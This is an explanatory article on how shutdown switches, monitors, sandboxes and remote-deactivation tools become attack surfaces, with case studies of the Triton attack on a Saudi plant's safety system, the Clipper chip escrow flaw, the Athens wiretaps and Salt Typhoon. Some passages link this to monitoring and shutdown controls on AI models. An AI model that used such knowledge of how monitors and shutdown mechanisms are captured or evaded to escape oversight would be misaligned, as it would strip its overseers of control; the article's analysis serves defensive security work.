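# When shutdown switches, monitors and containment tools become attack surfaces

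## Why a safety mechanism can itself be attacked

A safety mechanism is a part that engineers add to a system so that they can stop, watch, confine or disable it before it does harm. Examples include the emergency stop on a production line and the software that checks what an AI model is doing. The mechanism needs power over the system to work, so anyone who takes over that power or finds a flaw in the mechanism can do a great deal of damage. Security engineers call all the points at which someone could interfere with a system its attack surface. A safety mechanism removes some of those points but adds others.

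Other fields also have this problem, but it matters more in AI as developers come to control their models from outside. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on external mechanisms that monitor, steer and restrict a model without retraining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now have monitoring tools, but warns that these tools are imperfect and open to attack.

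### Four kinds of mechanism

A shutdown switch, or kill switch, stops a system or cuts off access to it on command. TechTarget's *kill switch* gives the familiar example of the big red button that halts factory machinery when a worker is in danger.

A monitor is software, or a team of people, that observes a system's activity and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A household burglar alarm is a simple monitor, and the ones companies run on their networks have more parts. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that install them, lists sensors on the network, small programs called agents on individual computers, servers that manage them, databases that store what they record, and consoles where staff read the results. Some of these products only report what they detect, while others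 also try to stop it.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Web browsers, for example, run the programs that arrive with a web page inside a sandbox, away from the user's files. Under the general rule in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox*, an untrusted program gets only an essential set of permissions and usually cannot reach the file system or the network. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also recommends sandboxing for industrial sites, and its *Application Isolation and Sandboxing* (2019) lists browser sandboxes among the ways to contain malicious software from the web.

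Remote deactivation means disabling or erasing a device through a command sent over a network. For example, someone who leaves a phone on a train can log in from another computer and erase it. This overlaps with the shutdown switch, but an attacker doesn't have to be near the device. Anyone with the owner's password and a connection can erase the phone, whereas an intruder has to get into a factory to press its red button.

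### What an attacker gains

All four mechanisms put things in one place that an attacker would otherwise have to collect piece by piece. The most obvious of these is access to many computers at once. A company that wants to watch or erase ten thousand laptops installs an agent on each and controls all the agents from one console. Sandboxes provide this access in a different way, since the same browser runs on a very large number of computers and a flaw in its sandbox is present on all of them.

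A safety mechanism may also need privileged access, meaning permission to do what ordinary users cannot. A monitor that could read only what an ordinary user reads would miss most of what it is meant to catch, and an erase command that needed the consent of whoever was holding the phone would be useless against a thief. NIST recognises this in its table of critical software, which includes network monitoring products that have special privileges on "a wide range of systems" or can change the state of those systems.

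The third attraction is that other defences allow the mechanism's commands. A laptop's security software is supposed to block a strange program that starts deleting files, but to allow an erase order from the company's own management tool, because otherwise the tool would fail when the company needed it. An intruder who controls the tool gets the same exemption. In March 2026, attackers used this kind of route to wipe devices at the medical technology company Stryker.

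Strengthening one part of a system can also lead attackers to target whoever holds the control. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook, Ross Anderson describes the electronic car immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting unless a chip in the key fob gives the right reply. Immobilisers worked as intended and made cars harder to steal, but they also led thieves to burgle houses for the keys, and some criminals who wanted a getaway car took one at gunpoint.

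### The trusted computing base

NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce its security policy, including hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and ordinary software. A security policy is a short statement of what the system must protect and from whom. The trusted computing base is therefore the set of parts whose failure can break the security of the whole system. For example, an operating system can limit the damage from a fault in a word processor by confining it, but a fault in the mechanism that does the confining can expose the whole system.

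The word "trusted" is misleading here. Anderson follows the US National Security Agency's usage, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an agency employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy. Calling a component trusted therefore describes how much damage it could do, not its quality.

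Adding a safety mechanism enlarges this set. Before a company installs a remote-erase tool, the safety of a laptop's files depends on the laptop and the person using it. Afterwards it also depends on the agent, the server that commands the agents, the accounts of the staff who log in to that server, and the supplier that sends out updates. Such dependence can arise without anyone deciding on it. Anderson describes a hospital whose patient-records system consults the personnel system to work out which nurse may see which file. The personnel system, previously an office tool, may now be critical to patients' privacy, safety or both.

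The mechanism can still be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10,000 laptops and that each has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year. The company should expect about 100 break-ins a year. A management tool halves that to 50, but carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that an intruder captures it and gets all 10,000 laptops at once, which adds 10 to the yearly average. The tool therefore lowers the expected loss from 100 laptops a year to 60. But the company now has a small chance of losing every laptop at once, which it hardly had before and which the average does not show.

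The standard remedy is to keep the trusted part small. In a 1972 study for the US government, the computer scientist James Anderson proposed that a single component, simple enough to analyse and test completely, should decide every request for access. Researchers have since proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core, meets its specification. Network monitors are far more complex, with agents, servers, databases and consoles. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* summarises another rule, from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, that users should share mechanisms only when they must, because a shared mechanism can become an unintended channel between them or a means of interference. This risk applies to central safety controls, which are shared very widely.

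### Four ways of going wrong

Someone exploits a safety mechanism by using a flaw in it to get into or out of the system it protects. For example, a web page exploits a browser's sandbox when it breaks out and reaches the user's files. The remedy is to find and repair the flaw.

A safety mechanism is captured when an unauthorised person gains control of it and it works as designed for them. A thief who learns a phone owner's password and uses it to erase the phone remotely has captured the deactivation feature, though the software may have no flaw to repair. The defences are passwords, limits on what one account can do, and measures such as two-person approval. Capture can also involve a software flaw, as when an intruder exploits one in a management server to take control of the agents it commands.

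Misuse is different because the person operating the mechanism is authorized to use it. They use it for a wrong purpose, or for one that others dispute. The dispute is often the hard part, and testing the software cannot settle it. For example, Anderson points out that to a company "security" may mean being able to monitor all its employees' email, while to the employees it may mean being able to write email without being monitored.

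In a false trigger, the mechanism acts when it should not, either through error or because someone provoked it. For monitors, NIST (2003) defines a false alarm as an alert set off by normal, harmless traffic. Provoked false triggers deserve more attention than they get, because a person who can reliably cause them in a plant's safety system can halt the plant without logging in to its shutdown controls.

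### Two basic errors, and why curing one feeds the other

Two errors underlie these four, and engineers of industrial plants have studied both for decades. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* describes them as a safety system failing to perform on demand and a safety system performing without a demand. A burglar can try to cause the first, so banks encrypt the link between a branch's alarm and the security company to stop a robber from forging the signal that all is well. A saboteur may prefer to cause the second by triggering a needless alarm.

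Making a safety system less likely to fail in an emergency can increase the risk that it shuts things down by mistake. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves in series, both open in normal operation. Closing either valve stops the flow, so if one fails in an emergency, the other can still shut the pipeline down. But either valve could also close by mistake and halt production, so false shutdowns happen twice as often as with one valve.

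The same trade-off appears with sensors. Suppose each sensor misses one emergency in a hundred and gives a false signal once in ten years. If a plant has two sensors and either can trigger a shutdown, it misses only one emergency in ten thousand (assuming the sensors' faults are independent) but shuts down needlessly every five years. If both must agree, needless shutdowns almost disappear, but the plant misses about two emergencies in a hundred. A common compromise is to use three sensors and shut down when any two agree. This misses about three emergencies in ten thousand and, if a faulty sensor takes three days to repair, Ye's formula gives one false shutdown in roughly 2,000 years.

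That last figure is too optimistic because some faults strike all the sensors together. Ye's formula includes a term for these shared faults. If they make up only one fault in twenty, the plant can expect a false shutdown about every 180 years, and nearly all of that risk comes from them. Ye is writing about accidents, but an attacker can cause a shared failure deliberately. Someone who finds a flaw in one of three identical sensors has found it in all three, so the calculation for independent failures no longer applies.

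A needless shutdown can cause harm even in an industrial plant, where engineers call it a "safe failure" because the equipment ends up in a safe state. Ye notes that frequent false shutdowns reduce production, force staff into restarts where they can make mistakes, and erode their trust until they bypass the safeguard, temporarily or for good. The safeguard can then be disconnected when a real emergency occurs. Elsewhere, the shutdown itself may be unsafe. Anderson mentions British hospitals where X-ray images reach the operating theatre through a server in a distant town, so shutting down that server can stop surgeons from operating.

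### What each mechanism puts at risk

Security specialists divide harm to information into three kinds, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines for US federal agencies. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authority, integrity when someone changes or destroys it without authority, and availability when people cannot access or use the information or the system.

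Whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters most depends on the system. In one NIST example, a police force rates the disclosure of its investigative files as high-impact, and a loss of integrity or availability as moderate. In another, the managers of a power plant see no harm in outsiders reading its live sensor data, but rate false or missing data as high-impact. They then raise the confidentiality rating of the whole control system from low to moderate, because a leak about how the system works could help an intruder.

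A monitor mostly endangers confidentiality, because it collects in one place information that was scattered over many machines. NIST warns that attackers often target monitors to prevent them from detecting an attack or to read the sensitive information they hold, such as computers' settings and known vulnerabilities. Many monitors can also block actions or change settings, which puts availability at risk.

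A shutdown switch mostly endangers availability, because its function is to take a system out of use. Pressing it gives an intruder no information, but an intruder who only wants to cause an outage doesn't need any. Remote deactivation also endangers availability when it locks a device. If it erases the device, it destroys information too, which is a loss of integrity under NIST's definitions. The danger from a sandbox depends on what lies outside it. If a program escapes onto an isolated test machine, there may be little for it to damage, but on an office network it could threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability.

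### What to ask of a case

An investigator comparing a sabotaged chemical plant with a disputed order to switch off an AI model has to ask the same questions about both. Who officially controlled the mechanism, and who actually did? If those are different people, the mechanism was captured. Otherwise, the dispute is about misuse or error. In which of the four ways above did the mechanism go wrong, and did it fail to act or act needlessly? Did the effect reach one machine, one company, or every customer of a supplier?

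The harm from an attack also depends on how soon someone notices it and whether the damage can be undone. Staff notice a false shutdown within minutes because their work stops, whereas a captured monitor can keep working normally for its owner while an intruder uses it too, perhaps for months. Operators can usually restart a stopped machine, though sometimes with some loss, and they can rebuild an erased laptop if they kept a backup, but they can't retrieve a file once an intruder has copied it.

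## The emergency shutdown system at a Saudi petrochemical plant

A refinery or chemical plant normally has two sets of automatic controls. One adjusts pumps, burners and valves to keep the plant producing, and the other, called the safety instrumented system, stops the process when it becomes dangerous. In 2017 intruders reached the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a large petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and installed malicious software known as Triton, or Trisis. The case became public that December in a Reuters report, which Fortune ran as *Hackers Successfully Shut Down Some ‘Critical Infrastructure’* (2017). It was the first reported breach of an industrial plant's safety system by hackers.

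### How a safety instrumented system works

Sensors measure conditions that can become dangerous, such as the pressure in a vessel. A controller, a small and very reliable computer, compares each reading with a limit that engineers set in advance. If the reading passes the limit, the controller closes a valve or cuts the power to a machine without human approval, and the plant goes into a safe state, which usually means it stops. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by a US industrial security company, gives the examples of halting rotating machinery and cutting off the flow or heating of a gas. A long account of the case that E&E News published in March 2019 compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker.

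Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three main processors that run the same program and vote on every decision, much like the three sensors in the earlier example. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. If all three fail, the controller can still put its valves and switches into a safe position, so it stops by default.

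The safety system must also be independent of the ordinary controls. As a made-up example, suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. The plant can then expect one accident every thousand years, but only if the two failures are unrelated. If whatever upsets the ordinary controls also disables the safety system, the plant can expect one every ten years.

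In practice, the separation is often weaker than it should be. Dragos found that many owners connect their control and safety systems to the same network, because this saves wiring and lets operators see the safety readings on their usual screens. An intruder who gets into the control network can then reach the safety controllers too. A firewall that lets data out of the safety system but blocks incoming commands closes that route, although engineers must then walk to a dedicated workstation to change the safety program. Complete separation is safer still, but it prevents the plant from using the safety sensors' readings in its everyday control.

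### Two shutdowns in one summer

Accounts differ on when the intruders arrived. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, puts their entry into the company's office network no later than May 2017. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues at FireEye, the US security company that Petro Rabigh hired to investigate, wrote in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders had been in the networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation that engineers use to program the safety controllers. The laboratory dates that step to late May 2017, which would put their entry around the middle of 2016.

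On 2 June 2017, one safety controller tripped and halted production. The intruders had set it off by accident, but nobody at the plant knew they were there. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed opportunity. The mistake was understandable, because a shutdown caused by an intruder can look just like an ordinary false trip.

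The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, when six controllers tripped. Control-room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The outage lasted ten days, but its scale is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown that cost about $938,000 in revenue, whereas E&E News reports that only part of the complex stopped. Petro Rabigh had yearly sales of more than $9 billion, or about a million dollars an hour, so either much of the plant kept running or the estimate leaves out most of the loss.

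This time engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which owned 37.5 per cent of Petro Rabigh. According to E&E News's sources, the security contractor Julian Gutmanis led the team. At first nobody could rule out sabotage by an employee. The investigators then found the Triton files and much other malicious software, and urged the company to bring in outside help, which led to FireEye's contract.

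The intruders noticed the investigation and began deleting their traces, but they tried to keep their access as the plant's staff changed passwords. They later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

### Why the shutdown exposed the intruders

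The controllers stopped the plant because a routine internal check failed. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the check compares the programs on the redundant processors, and in August they did not match. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. The controllers had detected an unexplained fault rather than an attack, and they were designed to stop the plant in that situation. In a 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue of attacks, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise attributes the discovery to a safety trip caused by a problem in the malware.

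The plant was therefore partly lucky. If Triton had worked properly and changed all three processors in the same way, the check might have found nothing to report. It also mattered that the controllers stopped by default. If they had only logged the error and kept running, the plant would have avoided ten days of lost production, but the intruders might have remained in place. The first shutdown was not enough to expose them, and staff had to look for a cause other than a broken part after the second.

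### A needless shutdown or an unprotected plant

An intruder who controls a safety system can make it shut the plant down needlessly or keep it from acting in an emergency. Dragos judged a needless shutdown much more likely because causing one takes less knowledge. An intruder can also disrupt production without tripping the system. If staff notice a change they cannot explain, they will doubt that the system still protects them and will probably cut or stop production while they investigate.

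Leaving the plant unprotected is worse, mainly because nobody notices. A disabled safety system looks the same as a working one until the plant needs it, so staff keep running the process at temperatures and pressures they would never accept without a working shutdown system. Galina Antova, co-founder of the security company Claroty, told Reuters that safety systems "could be fooled to indicate that everything is okay" while hackers damage a plant. An intruder who also holds the ordinary controls can deliberately push the pressure past the limit rather than wait for an accident.

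The intruders at Petro Rabigh had access to both systems. The controllers they altered protected equipment for burner management and sulphur recovery, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Gutmanis described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. E&E News cites as a comparison the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

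Dragos was more cautious about how close the plant had come to physical damage. To cause such damage, an attacker has to know where in a particular process losing the shutdown system would lead to a disaster that no other physical safeguard would prevent. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn all this by spying on a network. It also pointed out that a poorly secured safety system is not dangerous as long as it still fails safe, as the one at Petro Rabigh did twice.

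### What the intruders were trying to do

Investigators agree that intruders put Triton on the plant's safety controllers, that this caused the shutdowns and that nothing was physically damaged. The intruders' purpose is inferred. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems* quotes FireEye as concluding with "moderate confidence" that the intruders shut the plant down inadvertently while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

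The main argument for this view is that the intruders went on to the safety system when they didn't need it to cause an outage. FireEye's analysts, quoted in eWeek, explained that the intruders already had a reliable foothold in the ordinary controls and could have worked towards a shutdown from there. The extra work suggests that they wanted the option of causing an accident.

Other evidence suggests that no attack was imminent. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders did not use their access to the ordinary controls to study how the plant operated or to tamper with the process, although Dragos thinks a destructive attack would require detailed knowledge of that process. The intruders may have been preparing a weapon for later use, which Miller and colleagues consider common when states attack industrial sites. Some observers suggested to E&E News that the plant was only a place to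 practise. Dragos had not seen the files containing Triton's replacement instructions for the controllers when it wrote its report, and said that the effect on safety was unknown.

Governments later described the aim more firmly. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally. The British government cited evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and that the real goal was "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion, in its reasons for sanctions, which the Isle of Man Government reproduced. Both positions agree with FireEye's inference, but neither government has published enough evidence for an outsider to check it.

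### Attribution, sanctions and charges

Iran, an old rival of Saudi Arabia, was the first suspect because a hacking group that security companies link to the Iranian government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) later concluded with high confidence that a Russian government-owned laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, had supported the intrusion. FireEye had traced malicious activity to an internet address registered to the institute and linked the testing of some of the intruders' tools to a person who appeared to have been a professor there. The intruders' working hours also fitted Moscow time.

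FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton, and inferred only that the institute probably had the expertise to do so. FireEye also could not rule out that employees had acted without approval, though it thought this highly unlikely because they would have had to run a risky operation from their employer's network for years.

In October 2020 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, imposed sanctions on the institute, stating that it had knowingly undermined cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government (OFAC, 2020). The sanctions block any property the institute has under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from doing business with it (Orrick, *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware*, 2020).

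On 24 March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed a June 2021 indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Gladkikh faces two charges over damage to an energy facility, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, with a maximum of five. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise. Britain announced its own sanctions on the institute the day the indictment was unsealed. A week later the US Treasury added Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director to its sanctions list, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

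The indictment does not name the plant. E&E News had identified it as Petro Rabigh in 2019, and Idaho National Laboratory used the name in its case study three months after the charges became public.

### What officials told other plants to do

Much of the official advice concerns a physical key. It turns a switch on each Triconex controller that sets whether the controller's program can be changed, and the intruders could alter only the controllers that staff had left in the programming position. In 2022 the FBI told operators to audit these keys regularly, keep the controllers in locked cabinets and display an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. It also advised them to put safety systems on isolated networks and to use one-way links where other software needs data from those systems. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022),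 a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy, also lists separating office and plant networks among its first recommendations.

Schneider Electric's own investigation also found a previously unknown vulnerability in the controller, although Dragos had written in December 2017 that Triton did not rely on any inherent vulnerability in the company's equipment. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a version of the controller released in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and open to a similar attack.

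Copying the attack elsewhere would take considerable work because engineers configure each safety system for one plant. But by April 2019, FireEye had found the same intruders at a second critical infrastructure site. The FBI believes an attacker could adapt the approach to other manufacturers' safety systems, so it addressed its advice to operators of all brands.

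## Wiretap access built for police: the Clipper chip, Athens and Salt Typhoon

Lawful intercept is a monitoring function that the maker of a telephone network or device builds in so that police and other authorised officials can listen to a suspect's calls. An officer gets a court warrant and takes it to the phone company, whose staff enter the suspect's number. The company's exchange then copies each of the suspect's calls to a line that the police control. The function has to work silently so that the suspect doesn't notice, which means an intruder who gains control of it has most of a secret wiretap already built.

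In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) obliges phone companies to keep this wiretap function. Congress feared that rapid changes in technology would leave companies unable to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the telecommunications regulator, summarises the act's requirements. Carriers must be able to intercept a subscriber's communications, supply data on who called whom, and deliver both to the government. They must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of everything the court order does not cover.

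The act also bars police from dictating how a carrier designs its equipment. Under section 105, an interception within a carrier's "switching premises" may begin only with a court order or other lawful authority, and only if one of the carrier's employees takes part. In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

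### How the Clipper chip worked

A wiretap is of little use if the callers encrypt their conversation. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching device. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the US government feared criminals would buy it. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative encryption system that would let police decrypt calls, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy many of the new devices at more than $1,000 each.

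In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a new system built around the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant component containing a strong but secret cipher called Skipjack. The government would hold a spare key to every chip, which was known as key escrow. Manufacturers had a reason to accept this. US law treated encryption as a munition, so they needed a special licence to export it, but they could export products with the Clipper chip freely.

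*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes how police access to Clipper chip conversations worked. The two chips in a conversation encrypted it with a shared 80-bit secret number, the session key. Neither chip would decrypt anything until it received a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The package held the sending chip's 32-bit serial number and a copy of the session key, encrypted with another key unique to that chip. The last 16 bits were a checksum, a number calculated from other data that let the receiving chip detect an incorrect package. The sending chip encrypted the whole package with a "family key" common to all the chips.

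Police tapping the line would record the package along with the call, open it with the family key and read the serial number. They would then send that number, with proof of their authority, to two federal agencies that each held half of the chip's unique key. With both halves, police could decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call. Neither agency could supply a working key alone, so the design included a form of two-person approval.

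### What Blaze found in 1994

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped someone from using Clipper's strong cipher without giving the police a working copy of the key. The NSA supplied the test equipment, a computer card with the same escrow functions as Clipper, and agreed that he could publish the results.

The receiving Clipper chip did not know the sender's unique key, so it could not tell whether the package meant for police really contained the session key. It could only test the package's 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A sender could therefore try random packages until one passed. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept it and the encryption would work as usual, but police who opened the package would find meaningless numbers. Blaze measured 38 milliseconds per attempt, or about 42 minutes for an average search.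 That was too slow for a phone call but tolerable for email or a stored file, and 60 cards searching in parallel would need less than 45 seconds.

The flaw therefore let users evade the government's access. Some recent commentary wrongly describes it as a flaw that let outsiders use the back door. Blaze stated that none of the techniques would reveal the contents of anyone's encrypted messages, and in one respect they made users safer, because they removed the access field as a possible way in. The mistake matters because critics of AI shutdown laws and of remote controls on AI chips now cite Clipper as a precedent. Clipper is good evidence that a compulsory monitor can be hard to enforce, but it is not an example of outsiders taking one over.

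NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994 after a draft of Blaze's paper began to circulate, makes the same distinction. NIST added that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. It said that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably use a simpler method, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but with it NIST conceded a larger point to critics, who had asked from the start why criminals would use a system the government had promised to decrypt.

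The flaw would have been awkward to repair. At the speed Blaze measured, a 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search to about five years on one card, but the package had no room for it. Blaze also considered chips that would stop working, or even destroy themselves, after receiving too many invalid packages. This would have made evasion harder, but an attacker could then have triggered the shutdown on someone else's chip by injecting noise into the line.

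AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a stronger checksum, partly because it required special hardware for something that software could increasingly do at almost no cost. The growing database of keys would also have been a very attractive target, and outsiders might have used it to listen in. The government tried several successors. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) examined the technical risks and costs of such schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. By the end of the decade, officials had given up and relaxed the export rules.

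### The phone taps in Athens

In Athens, intruders took over the wiretap equipment in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and used it for about seven months in 2004 and 2005 to tap about 100 mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, who read hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, give the fullest technical account in *The Athens Affair*.

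Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's exchanges, divided lawful intercept into two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied the calls, and the other was an optional management program in which staff entered each court order. Both kept a list of taps, so an auditor could compare the lists and investigate any tap without a matching order. A software upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone the part that could copy anyone's calls, but the company had not bought the management program, so it lacked the usual way to check for unauthorized taps.

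The intruders added their own software to four exchanges. The software sent a copy of each tapped call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones and hid its activity from Vodafone's engineers. Vodafone might not have detected the intruders even if it had bought the management program, because they also kept their list of targets out of the exchanges' official records.

The Athens intruders, like those at Petro Rabigh, exposed themselves by accident. On 24 January 2005 they updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. The exchange produced an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. On 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone that its exchanges contained unauthorised software. On 8 March Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove it, and informed the government two days later.

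Sources differ on when the tapping began. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) repeats a minister's statement that it started in June 2004. Prevelakis and Spinellis date the first installation to between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics. Someone registered five of the 14 phones in June and the other nine on 4 August, so the June date may refer to the preparations.

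### What the Greek inquiries left open

Vodafone acted hastily and destroyed much of the evidence. Removing the software almost certainly warned the intruders, giving them a chance to switch off their phones before the police traced them. In July 2005 the company upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchanges, which wiped their records, and it kept no backups. It also destroyed a visitors' book under its normal six-month retention rule. The police could have seized the equipment but apparently feared disrupting the phone network. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million, later reduced to about €50 million according to KEDISA, a Greek research centre.

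Nobody has established how many of the calls the intruders heard or recorded, or whether they had help inside the company. An Athens company had written software for Ericsson's exchanges for 15 years, so much of the expertise was available locally. Suspicion also fell on the United States. In February 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for William George Basil, a CIA official who had worked at the US embassy, for alleged espionage and eavesdropping. A prosecutor proposed a trial the following year, when Basil's whereabouts were unknown, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*.

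The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) gives a different account of who was in charge of the taps. It relies heavily on one unnamed former US intelligence official, who said the NSA had installed them with the Greek government's approval, to protect the Olympics from terrorists. According to this account, the agency had promised to remove the taps afterwards but secretly switched them back on. The NSA's director at the time would not discuss the matter, and a later deputy director neither confirmed nor denied it. If the account is true, the taps became unauthorised when the Games ended, although the same people were operating them.

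The death of Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece, is also unresolved. He was found dead at home on 9 March 2005, the day after the order to remove the software. A prosecutor closed the first investigation in 2006, having found no sign of a crime against him but a causal link between his death and the wiretapping. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Greece had not investigated the death effectively, and The Press Project, a Greek news site, reports that a later inquiry deemed it a murder. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no evidence that Tsalikidis had taken part in the wiretapping.

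### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press revealed that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone and internet companies. According to the FCC, the Chinese government sponsors the group, which breached at least eight US companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. The intruders used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, so they did not need a secret flaw in the wiretap equipment.

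The FBI and CISA (2024) gave the main official account of what the intruders took in a joint statement on 13 November. The agencies confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The intruders had also copied some of the information that American law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. The FBI and CISA did not mention CALEA or say that anyone had entered a wiretap system.

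Press reports went further and described access to the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. An Associated Press story carried by the Milwaukee Independent was more cautious, inferring from the official wording that the hackers may have been trying to compromise surveillance programmes. The confirmed facts fit several possibilities. The intruders may have copied old records a carrier had gathered for a court. They may have read a list of current wiretap targets, which could tell a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching. Or they may have used the listening function themselves, as the intruders in Athens did. Only in this last case would they have captured the function, and the joint statement does not establish that they did.

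### Should anyone build the access?

Supporters of police access argue that a court's power to order a wiretap is of little use if nobody can carry out the order. CALEA is based on this argument. NIST defended Clipper as a way to give the public more privacy than ordinary phones did while preserving lawful wiretaps. Law enforcement agencies warned that without such access, encryption would help criminals, spies and terrorists hide their activities.

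Many security researchers reply that a system cannot distinguish a police officer from an intruder who has the same access. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the Athens case as evidence that built-in intercept functions invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed good records and procedures, which Vodafone lacked, so a defender of lawful intercept could blame the way Vodafone ran its network. But the intruders needed the listening function to be there first, and Vodafone had received it in an upgrade without any means to manage it.

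Encrypting each call all the way from one phone to the other would probably have defeated the Athens taps. Mobile calls were encrypted over the radio link but not inside Vodafone's core network, where the intruders copied them. But as Prevelakis and Spinellis point out, end-to-end encryption would also have made legal wiretaps very difficult. Any technical setting that preserved the police's access at that point in the network would also have left an opportunity for an intruder.

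The dispute therefore depends partly on how much police lose without special access. Blaze cites the US government's count for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Police had adapted by obtaining unencrypted copies or keys from the computers at either end, which works against chosen suspects but not against everyone at once. These figures are weaker evidence today because they predate the spread of end-to-end encryption in popular messaging apps. They also leave out cases in which police never sought a wiretap because they expected it to fail.

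### Who must keep intruders out

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of US administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It reasoned that section 105, which requires carriers to "ensure" that interceptions happen only with lawful authority, also requires them to keep out foreign spies and criminals. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It added that failing to fix known vulnerabilities would also appear to break the law.

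The ruling covered a carrier's whole business, because an intruder who gets in through an office computer or a supplier can move from there towards a well-protected exchange. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

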